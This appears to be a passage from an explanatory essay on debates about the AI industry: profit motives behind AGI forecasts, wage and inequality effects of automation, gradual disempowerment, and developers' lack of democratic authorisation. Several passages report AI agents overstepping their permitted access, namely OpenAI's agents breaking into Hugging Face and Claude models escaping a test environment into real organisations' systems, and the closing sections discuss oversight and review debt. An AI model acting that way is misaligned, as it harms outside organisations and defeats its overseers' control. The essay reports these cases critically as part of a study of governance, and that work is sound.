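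A better test would include people who have nothing to sell. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares Andreessen's manifesto with texts from two research organisations: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that AI will kill everyone, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does now. It concludes that believers in catastrophe, enthusiasts and critical scholars all tend to treat the technology's path as fixed. It argues that some critical scholars imply AI's harms are so deeply built in that regulation is futile, although DAIR insists in its own text that communities can refuse harmful systems. MIRI sells no AI products and wants governments to halt or strictly control development, so a company's commercial position cannot be the only reason people expect AGI.

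### Criticism that helps its target

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) think that people who attack a company's claims often help the company when they believe they are weakening it. Their paper, *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, describes five "decoys", debates that seem to challenge the AI industry but draw attention away from who controls its money, chips and data centres. Companies create some decoys on purpose, and well-meaning critics create others.

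Debate about what AI is keeps the term in the public eye, and because the term is vague, companies can attach it to almost any product. People who argue about when AGI will arrive take for granted that it will. Even inviting local people to help design an AI system can suggest that the system is coming whatever they say. Predictions of mass unemployment can give cover to employers who are cutting staff or moving work abroad for ordinary reasons. Talk of safety suggests that the companies are best placed to provide it. Regulation can favour established companies if they help to write it. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license AI developers, and a licence can be a serious obstacle for a newcomer.

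Critics whose grants depend on AI being important have a reason, like the companies, to say that it is. Vertesi and colleagues recall that in 2023 academics and charities had to present their work as advancing AI or criticising it to get funding.

Researchers could measure some of these effects, for example by tracking grants or counting the companies that a licensing law shuts out. The general theory is harder to test, because if the industry gains from praise and also from doubts about its products, its safety and its effect on jobs, almost anything a critic does will seem to confirm the theory. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which would be odd if they thought regulation in general served them. The narrower claim that companies welcome rules they help to write and resist the rest fits both the Senate hearing and the fight over the bill.

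### Whether warnings of catastrophe are also advertising

AI Now argues that warnings about human extinction also promote AI, because a technology dangerous enough to end civilisation must be immensely powerful. In its view, this impression leads readers to take the companies more seriously, customers to adopt their products, and governments to worry more about getting the technology before China does. O'Sullivan adds that the warnings present executives as reluctant guardians who alone understand the danger and so need money and freedom to deal with it.

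The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* applies this argument to Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. Seventeen days after the essay appeared, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The article reads the essay as both a warning and a pitch, because investors want to own part of the most consequential technology in history and a reputation for responsibility sets Anthropic apart from its competitors. The timing proves little, since negotiations over such a large sum probably began before the essay was published. The article also allows that the warnings may be sincere, and argues that even executives who wanted to stop could not easily do so, because staff would leave for competitors, investors would sue and China would continue.

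Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, explain why warnings of extinction might cost a company little. If AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it escapes control, profits no longer matter because everyone is dead. Such a warning therefore doesn't threaten a company's profits the way a complaint about pollution or discrimination does. But this argument leaves out the cases in between. An AI system can escape its developer's control and do real damage while courts, customers and regulators can still respond, as happened on a small scale when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

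Those who think the warnings are sincere can reasonably reply that if fear of extinction sold AI, the people with the most AI to sell would spread it, and for years most of them did the opposite. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman, by contrast, wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. As OpenAI grew, he said less about extinction, and *The Intelligence Age* does not mention it. Researchers outside the companies, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, give similar warnings and have no product to promote.

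This is strong evidence against the idea that the whole industry invented the danger to sell its products. It is weaker evidence against the narrower suspicion that young companies played up the danger to attract money and staff. Microsoft and Amazon already had customers and much to lose from regulation, while a new laboratory had to persuade investors and scientists that its work mattered more than anything else they could do. Altman's record fits that suspicion only in part. He warned of extinction when OpenAI needed recruits and later said less about it, but in between, as Vertesi and colleagues recount, he told US senators in a May 2023 hearing that he was worried about existential risks from rogue AI. He may also have honestly changed his mind later. Amodei, by contrast, wrote about AI's benefits in 2024 and returned to its dangers in 2026, when Anthropic was much larger and more exposed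 to regulation.

### Belief as a motive

The pursuit of AGI may have causes besides investors' money. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a 2024 paper on how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, wrote the paper with Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to defend some of the ideas it attacks.

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to enhance people through technology. Extropians and cosmists hope that humans or their successors will spread through space, and singularitarians expect a superhuman machine fairly soon. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which sought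 to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that racism, ableism and other eugenic attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They also argue that talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps developers avoid accountability.

Gebru and Torres's account differs from the argument about investors because people who believe their forecasts would make them even without a financial motive to exaggerate. If Gebru and Torres are right about what the builders believe, the forecasts are more sincere than the investor argument suggests, though not necessarily more accurate.

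In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that the label groups together people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle other planets. Brennan grants that the label has some use, because Yudkowsky and Andreessen share premises that an outsider might miss, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the whole future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But people who share these premises can still have different goals, and on this view the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is the factual question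 of how likely AI is to cause extinction.

The link to eugenics has a similar weakness. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed statistical regression, which hospitals use without adopting his views on breeding. People can use an idea's history to decide where to look for prejudice, but to show that the prejudice persists, they need evidence about how today's developers think and what their systems do.

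The paper's practical advice does not depend on this history. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because a proper safety test requires a defined task. If a program reads breast scans, doctors can test it on thousands of scans whose outcomes they know, but nobody can assemble an equivalent set of test cases for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

### Motive and truth

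A person can profit from a true statement. An umbrella shop gains from a forecast of rain, but the forecast may still be correct. A profit motive, however, affects how much the statement should persuade anyone else.

Under Bayes' rule, a listener who hears a prediction should multiply their existing odds that it is true by a ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would make the prediction if it were true divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. For example, a listener might think there is a 20 per cent chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, which is odds of one to four. An independent forecaster then predicts that it will. If the forecaster would make this prediction 80 per cent of the time when it was true and 20 per cent of the time when it was false, the ratio is four, and the listener's odds rise to one to one, or 50 per cent.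 If a chief executive would make the same prediction 95 per cent of the time either way, because the company needs investors, the ratio is one and the prediction should not change the listener's odds.

A forecast's usefulness to investors should not lower your estimate of its accuracy either. Concluding that a forecast must be false because it is good for business is as much of an error as simply believing it. AI Now comes close to this error when it moves from the usefulness of AGI talk to the claim that the talk hides "the shallowness of today's AI models". The institute also wrote in 2025 that no profit-making uses of AI were on the horizon. Anthropic's sales in 2026 don't establish that it made a profit, but they show that customers had found uses they would pay for.

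Direct evidence against a forecast is a better reason to doubt it than who gains from it. AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, though the survey dates from early 2025 and AI has advanced a great deal since.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. When Altman conceded in August 2026 that AI's economic effects were arriving more slowly than he had expected, he gave investors a reason to pay less for OpenAI. Warnings of catastrophe may well frighten off customers and invite regulation while also attracting capital, so it is unclear whether they go against the speaker's interests too.

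### Who chooses the subject

The argument from motive is stronger as an explanation of what people talk about. An executive can be right and sincere and still steer public debate towards the questions that suit the company. In the two essays that Barkett studied, the poor countries are full of people AI will rescue, but those people have no part in deciding what to build or which risks to accept. AI Now finds that forecasts treat workers the same way, as victims of a great change and seldom as people who know their jobs and could help decide how to use AI in them. Nurses, for example, have fought for a say in how hospitals bring AI into patient care.

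O'Sullivan lists harms that do not depend on superintelligence. In Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices set workers' routes and track their breaks, and people in poorer countries look at violent and abusive material all day to train the filters that protect users. O'Sullivan argues that governments have put more energy into future dangers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI mentioned labour and civil rights but imposed its strongest duties on the developers of very large models, and Britain set up a taskforce that dealt mainly with extreme risks.

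These examples show where governments directed their efforts, but not that fear of superintelligence took anything away from warehouse workers. Governments neglected such workers long before anyone in power had heard of AGI, and O'Sullivan acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act covers present harms as well as future ones. To establish a trade-off, someone would have to show that money, staff or legislative time moved from one problem to the other. Müller and Spielkamp offer a start by citing the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, gave to AI safety research, but this figure is not evidence of what the money would otherwise have paid for.

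Barkett argues that Altman's and Amodei's visions of the future cannot replace a wider public debate about it, without claiming that the visions are wrong. Such a debate would be difficult because AI developers do not know exactly what their next system will be able to do, whereas engineers can tell citizens where a new road will go and what it will cost. Barkett still wants public forums in which the companies have to appear as businesses, with interests that others can challenge. A share prospectus already does part of this, since the law makes a company set out its finances and the risks it faces. But a prospectus is addressed to investors, who only have to decide whether to buy the shares.

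## The argument that AI's gains may not be shared

Even sincere and accurate forecasts of abundance describe only how much an economy will produce. Most people live on their wages, so critics who argue that AI's gains may not be shared ask what will happen to wages when machines can do much of the work. They draw on economic theory, older than AI, about whether a new machine makes workers more valuable to an employer or easier to do without.

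### When technology has raised pay

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared a Nobel prize in 2024, argue from history that new technology has raised workers' pay only when it both created new tasks for people or more demand for labour in related industries and came at a time when workers could bargain for a share of the gain. "Technological change is never enough by itself to raise wages," they write (quoted in City Journal).

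*Power and Progress*, according to Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book, uses the American car industry as its favourable example of shared gains. The industry made about 30,000 cars in 1900 and two to three million a year in the 1920s, so it needed far more workers. Strong demand for labour also helped trade unions to grow, which could then press Henry Ford and other industrialists for higher wages.

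The power loom spread through Britain between 1800 and 1820, and handloom weavers' wages collapsed, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how a smaller number of power-loom workers, who earned less and worked in dangerous conditions, replaced several hundred thousand skilled, well-paid weavers. The weavers had few other jobs to go to. The Stone Center finds that real wages across the British economy stayed largely flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s, even though the economy was booming.

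It is uncertain how far this case generalises. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge that historians dispute the course of wages outside weaving. In *Live Long and Prosper*, a review of their book, Loungani (2023) says they claim that workers' incomes did not rise for almost a hundred years, far longer than the flat period the Stone Center describes. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economist Noah Smith objects that the book's examples do not support its story of out-of-touch technologists who invented the wrong things and hurt workers. He also questions its definition of power, which includes persuasion in an open democracy. If winning a public argument counts as power, it is hard to imagine a wage rise in which power played no part.

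The book credits unions with helping to raise average wages after 1840, which City Journal disputes. Those unions grew in the late nineteenth century, so if wages were already rising in the 1840s, growing demand for labour probably explains much of the early increase. The weavers' history is still good evidence for the narrower claim that a technology can enrich a country while ruining a trade, and that any recovery may come too late for the people who lost their living.

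### How a richer economy can pay lower wages

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which is everything used in production besides labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and its workers receive 60, a labour share of 60 per cent. AI then doubles output to 200. If the labour share stays at 60 per cent, total wages double to 120. If it falls to 30 per cent, workers receive 60, as before, and the owners take the whole gain. If it falls to 25 per cent, total wages drop to 50 in an economy twice as rich, while the owners' income rises from 40 to 150.

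Total wages are the labour share multiplied by output, so they fall only if the labour share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. If output grew tenfold, a labour share that started at 60 per cent would have to drop below 6 per cent before total wages fell. A falling labour share is therefore not enough to show that workers are losing.

That depends on whether machines complement workers or substitute for them. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, explain the difference with hammers in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). Hammers and hands are complements, because a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, and hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. A robot that swings its own hammer is a substitute, because an employer can add another robot without hiring anyone.

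Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms swap workers for equipment, or the reverse. In an example from Albrecht (2026), *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is 2. Adding equipment increases its owners' share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, the return on each piece of equipment falls so much that their share shrinks.

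If owners again start out earning 40 and workers 60, and the number of machines per worker quadruples, the effect on the labour share depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of one half, the income from each machine relative to wages falls to a sixteenth of its old level. Even with four times as many machines, the owners' total income relative to the workers' falls to a quarter of its old level, and the labour share rises to about 86 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, the income from each machine relative to wages only halves, so the owners' total relative to the workers' doubles and the labour share falls to about 43 per cent.

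Most economists think the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates that found capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They conclude that saving by the rich has tended to correct itself, because more capital lowered the return on capital and raised wages.

In the standard model, adding machines of an existing kind raises wages even with an elasticity of 2, though it raises owners' income faster. Total wages can fall from 60 to 50 only if the technology changes so that machines take over tasks people used to do, as the power loom did.

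### When machines can do nearly all the work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with a calculator, which does arithmetic but leaves a person to decide which sum to do, while AI can increasingly do both. The paper uses this example to explain what the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz call "worker-replacing technological change", in which people can no longer move into more complex work.

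Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask whether governments should encourage inventions that raise the demand for labour. In their model, this steering helps most where the welfare system is inefficient, because well-paid jobs can then support people's incomes better than the state can. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering grow at first. Past a certain threshold they shrink, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Creating new tasks for workers, one of Acemoglu and Johnson's conditions for shared gains, is therefore a better response to partial automation than to automation that can also take over the new tasks.

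Trammell and Patel examine that world without saying when it might arrive. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers, but will probably be right about a future in which it does not.

They compare capital with water in a desert where a few people own all the oases. If every owner digs more wells, the price of water eventually falls faster than the quantity rises, so the owners' combined income drops and everyone else benefits. Capital has behaved like this because machines without workers were nearly useless. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100 per cent.

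Incomes would then be as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth, and Trammell and Patel put it at well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Poorer families hold much of their wealth in their houses, which would gain little value from AI because they aren't used to make robots or chips.

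The gap could also keep widening. If two families start with $1 million each and reinvest everything, but one earns 10 per cent a year and the other 8 per cent, the first will be 2.5 times as rich after 50 years and more than six times as rich after a century. Large investors can often buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small savers. Wages now let some people without an inheritance catch up, but in such an economy a person's wealth would depend almost entirely on what their parents left them.

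Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown quickly by importing equipment and methods that make their workers more productive, but such imports help much less if workers are no longer needed. If Trammell and Patel are right, full automation would undercut part of Amodei's "dream scenario" for developing economies.

However, they are describing shares of income, and they allow that wages might be very high in absolute terms. Today's rich would not necessarily keep their position, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

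### Three replies

Albrecht, an economist, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but thinks Trammell and Patel move too quickly from a rising share to one near 100 per cent. For labour's share to vanish, either people must have no advantage left in any task, or capital must keep growing without limit. The second possibility requires each additional machine to earn enough to be worth buying, however many already exist. Fast progress makes this harder, because the same advances that let AI replace workers also make older machines obsolete. If machines lose 30 per cent of their value a year to obsolescence and wear, and savers want a 3 per cent return, new machines must always earn at least 33 per cent of their price a year.

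Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be very high, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether they would stay high. Albrecht's less extreme middle scenario has capital's share rising to perhaps 60 or 70 per cent. At the upper figure, labour's share would be 30 per cent, and workers would gain nothing if output doubled, though total wages would double if it quadrupled. New tasks for people can therefore keep the labour share above zero without guaranteeing that workers do well.

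Optimists also reply that falling prices will spread the gains, and the example of the oases supports them as long as some important work still needs people. As AI services became cheap, households would spend less of their budgets on them and more on what only people could provide, so the labour share could even rise. Without such work, incomes could fall faster than prices, and some prices might even rise, which could leave people unable to afford land or energy even if software were cheap. In earlier work that Kulveit and colleagues discuss, Korinek and Stiglitz considered an economy in which AI multiplies so fast that competition for resources makes basic necessities unaffordable for people.

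A government could also tax the owners and share the proceeds. Trammell and Patel argue that this would be easier in one respect, because the state would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They favour a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners cannot avoid it by building elsewhere. Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying it. If savers insist on 5 per cent after tax and the state takes half, they will fund only machines that earn at least 10 per cent before tax. Companies then have fewer machines, each worker produces less and wages fall. This objection matters less as labour's share of income approaches zero, but most people would then depend on a government's willingness to collect the tax and pay it out.

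### Work as a source of political power

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a government would stay willing. They distinguish two ways people keep institutions working in their interests. One is deliberate, through votes, strikes, boycotts and choices about what to buy. The other usually goes unnoticed, because it comes from institutions needing people to run. A state needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its decisions and soldiers to defend it, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. These needs give a state a reason to educate its population and to avoid provoking it too far.

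AI could remove those reasons one at a time. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, the state would lose little revenue by neglecting schools. If machines did the work of police and soldiers, there would be no one to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Competition could bring this about without a plot by AI systems or anyone else. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI make them faster, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Companies that grow rich this way can spend more on lobbying against rules that would stop them.

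People could live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less say over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to obtain necessities even though the economy looks rich by standard measures.

Redistribution would solve the problem of lost income but could worsen the imbalance of power between governments and citizens. Today a government depends on its citizens for money. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies and sent every household a payment, citizens would depend on the government instead, and it could punish a region or a party's supporters by threatening to stop their payments.

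Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. Countries that live on oil or minerals often do worse for ordinary people than countries that live on their citizens' work, a pattern economists call the "resource curse." A government funded by oil has less reason to build schools, because schools do not increase oil production. Drago and Laine apply this to the common reply that parents will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but a state that gains nothing from an educated workforce has less reason to pay for them, and parents without wages cannot pay for them either.

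Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how widely the results of resource wealth can differ. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler from the 1970s on. In research that *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog report that Oman cut deaths in early childhood from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president kept the money, the figure fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt pushed rulers such as Oman's to build welfare states. Drago and Laine expect such threats to stop working, because AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolts easier to suppress.

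Amodei accepts the core of the argument. In January 2026 he wrote that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that democracy's implicit social contract may stop working if people lose the leverage this gives them. He worries that this has already begun. He also fears that a handful of people could one day operate an army of drones without needing anyone else's cooperation.

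### Whether votes and law can outlast economic leverage

People who do no paid work can still have political power. Retired people produce little for the market, yet politicians in most democracies are wary of cutting their pensions because they vote in large numbers. This counts against the idea that political power simply follows economic usefulness. But pensioners live among working relatives who expect to retire themselves, and no country has yet had an electorate in which hardly anyone worked.

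Oil states offer a closer test. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Norway, a stable democracy since 1905, had honest officials, working courts and an attentive press before it found oil, and its people have shared in the wealth.

Norway is the best evidence that votes and law can control a large source of income that does not depend on most people's work. But oil provides only about 30 per cent of its state revenue, and the state still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, ministries and army. Its institutions have survived a partial loss of citizens' economic leverage, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a nearly total one.

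Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even that. They argue that real power may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that AI may spread destructive abilities widely. They compare the problem to physical fitness, which used to come from work but now has to be maintained at the gym. A society could likewise find deliberate ways to keep power widely shared. In a comment on the essay, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that biological weapons threaten people far more than a state that runs on machines. A government that feared such weapons would also have a reason to want fewer free people. The reply is persuasive about violence, but it does not rule out peaceful ways of sharing power, such as wide ownership of capital.

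Legal scholar Scott Veitch is more doubtful about law. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that investment in AI is a bet that human labour will lose value, and that autonomous AI will escape the law because software is not a legal person and does not fear punishment. The second claim goes too far, since a dog is not a legal person either and courts can make its owner pay for the damage it does. Veitch's point about dependence is stronger, because a government would find it hard to discipline a supplier if its own departments could not function without it. An executive at Palantir, a data company, said in 2021 that it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system".

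People may also act before they lose their leverage. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that worsens the loss of control, as if societies would not seriously resist. People act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money, which can make it fail. Workers who expect to become unnecessary can strike, organise and vote for limits while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička calls the upheaval that might follow a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before the technology that people fear.

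This makes a quiet, unopposed decline less likely, but it does not show that the opposition would win. A long strike can give an employer another reason to buy machines. Kulveit and colleagues also point to a problem that no electorate can solve alone. If some countries gave up part of AI's economic benefits to keep their citizens influential, the world's most powerful economies might end up being those whose citizens had the least power.

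## The argument that private developers rule without consent

*Gradual Disempowerment* warns that people may lose political power once machines do most of their work. Critics who argue that private developers rule without consent think people already have no power over one of the most important decisions of the century, which is whether companies should build ever more capable AI, and how fast.

The argument has four steps. Frontier developers make choices that create serious risks for people who are not their customers. These choices resemble public decisions, such as where to build a nuclear power station. Anyone who makes a public decision needs authorisation from the people it affects, or from their representatives, and must be accountable to them afterwards. Frontier developers are neither authorised nor accountable in this way, so they have no right to make these choices, even if they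 choose well.

### Risks to people who are not customers

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the working systems of real organisations. An organisation could be exposed in this way without buying anything from Anthropic, as long as it had computers on the internet.

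The size of the larger risks is a matter of judgement. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing of alignment, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. The argument holds even if the chance is far lower. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and few governments would let a factory run that risk for the sake of its customers.

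However, a choice does not become a public matter just because it endangers other people. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day without asking them, and nobody could drive if every pedestrian had a veto. Instead, legislatures set speed limits, require licences and insurance, and let courts punish dangerous driving. Pedestrians have not agreed to each driver's journey, but elected representatives made the rules and can change them. The argument about AI is therefore best understood as a demand for similar rules, not for everyone's individual consent.

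Most companies may take ordinary business risks without a special mandate, so critics need to explain why frontier AI is different. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that once AI development reaches the stage where a private company's decisions could affect humanity as a whole, the changes may be so profound that they require democratic consent. Lazar and Pascal go further in *AGI and Democracy*, asking whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all. They want people to shape the project now because the public may not get another chance.

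### Altman and the "bad things"

In an interview that Politico published on 4 October 2026, Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people "having the agency". *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he would not give up those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. He excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI, from this trade-off. *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026) gives his reason, which is that he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with the technology.

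The remark is less shocking than it sounds, since every society that allows cars accepts some road deaths. Critics object to who makes such choices. Austin (2026) writes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that "nobody elected Altman to make that choice." Anyone may give an opinion, as Altman did, but OpenAI also decides which requests its models will refuse and when to release them, and people outside the company bear some of the consequences.

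Even if an AI model does far more good than harm, the people it harms may not have agreed to the risk. Suppose that for every million people the model helps at work, criminals use it to defraud a thousand others. That ratio of a thousand to one is as favourable as Altman expects. But the victims may include pensioners who have never used AI, and nobody asked them whether they would risk their savings so that others could work faster. An elected government might still decide that the benefits justify the harm. It would have to defend that decision to the pensioners, who can vote, and it could tax those who benefit to compensate the victims.

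Altman has replied that some people want "a single lab in San Francisco" to keep the technology, make sure nothing bad happens and "dole out the benefits", which he called a "completely unacceptable trade-off". Anthropic responded that the rules it proposes would cover only frontier models. Altman is right that withholding AI is also a choice made for others. A patient whom an unreleased model could have helped had no say in withholding it. But this widens the problem of authority, because whether a company releases a model or keeps it, its executives are deciding for people who did not choose them.

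Altman answers that people should have access to AI so they can decide for themselves how to use it. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, object that technology companies use the language of democracy without giving people a way to govern the technology collectively. They recall a 1950s laboratory kit that let parents buy uranium for their children. Many families gained access to uranium, but their neighbours had no say in whether shops should sell it.

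### Public authority without public authorisation

The argument can rest on powers that technology companies use every day, as well as on the risk of catastrophe. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) notes that search engines influence what people can find out, social networks decide whose posts spread, and AI developers write rules for what their models will say to users around the world. Abiri calls this "de facto public authority", which companies exercise without the usual forms of public authorisation.

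Better alignment would not solve this problem, because a system can pursue good goals that its maker had no right to set for everyone. In Abiri's view, even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. The precedent is social networks, which made it much easier to publish and organise, but the public still came to ask why a handful of companies should control so much of what people say and see.

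Companies have responded by imitating government institutions. Meta, for example, set up a court-like Oversight Board that reviews the company's decisions about posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but they do not justify Meta having this power in the first place. The same objection applies to the "constitutions" that AI developers write for their models. Abiri wants legislatures, regulators and other institutions that people already recognise as representing them to write the most important rules. Public consultation helps only if the participants are representative, the proceedings are open, and the institution consulting them must either adopt their proposals or justify its refusal.

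Abiri takes a definition of legitimacy from sociology, as a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that its use is rightful. This definition is a weakness in the account because such a belief can be mistaken. Abiri cites survey research in China which found that legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see policies as more legitimate, including censorship of online speech. If belief were enough, a developer could acquire authority through good publicity. Abiri's account is useful for predicting when people will resist AI companies, but judging whether their resistance is right requires another standard.

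### Freedom and the kindly master

One such standard comes from the republican tradition in philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party. It holds that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, whereas on the more familiar view they are free as long as nobody does. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Hamilton (2025) asks readers of *Digital Domination* to imagine a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any moment and the slave has to behave accordingly.

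Republican political theorists call this condition domination. By Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make. The remedy is "antipower", some means for the weaker party to hold the stronger one to account. Interference itself may be harmless, as in Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard.

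If this is right, the character of AI executives matters much less than people tend to think. *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (Aronoff, 2026) argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and morals instead of how to regulate their companies. Altman himself complains about a laboratory that doles out benefits, which would make it a kindly master, but OpenAI's users are in a similar position. Hamilton describes how Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, and OpenAI cut off his access to stop it. Many voters would approve, but a private company was deciding who could stand for public office, and voters could not overrule it.

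Most of Hamilton's cases concern social media and advertising, and the theory fits only some of what frontier developers do. It fits their power over people who depend on their models. A hospital that has built its records system around one model is at the developer's mercy if the developer can change or withdraw the model at will. The theory fits accidents less well, because Pettit counts an act as interference only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's options. A developer whose agents escape and commit a break-in did not intend it, though a developer that knowingly ran the risk is a borderline case. The argument from imposed risk covers these accidents better, so critics need both arguments.

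Rost describes the developers' position as domination in Pettit's sense, because people affected by a release have no practical way to contest it. Rost rated frontier developers' voluntary safety commitments as failing on legitimacy, accountability and non-domination. Rost adds that these failures may have less to do with how capable the models are than with the commitments being voluntary, in which case ordinary law could fix much of the problem.

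Republican liberty and Abiri's idea of legitimacy can lead to different verdicts on the same company. A company that the public loved but nobody could stop would have sociological legitimacy and still dominate people. A company that the public distrusted but a regulator could close tomorrow would lack that legitimacy without dominating people.

### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues turn the argument into questions that a company can answer. In *Who Can Say No?*, control means that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and stop or limit an action in time to change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to act. An off switch for an AI system is therefore only part of control, because somebody also needs the information, independence, authority and time to use it.

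The paper asks who inside a company can stop the training or use of a system, not just recommend a delay, and who answers for letting it go ahead. Before a rocket launch, for example, the controller at any station can hold the rocket by reporting "no-go", without having to persuade anyone. The paper also asks who outside the company checks its decisions, and what they can do if they disagree. It found no laboratory that had yet named anyone outside it with the power to stop anything.

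Finally, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and a proper review takes six. After two years, the developer will have built six models, and a single review team will have finished reviewing three. More teams would clear the backlog, but each review would still end two months after the next model was complete. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long building and checking take, and to say in advance what must be complete before the next step, though they do not claim that checking must always be quicker than building. The danger is that a company carries unresolved problems from one model into the next, which they call "review debt". Such delays can arise even with full access to a system. In the OpenAI incident, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised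 traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July.

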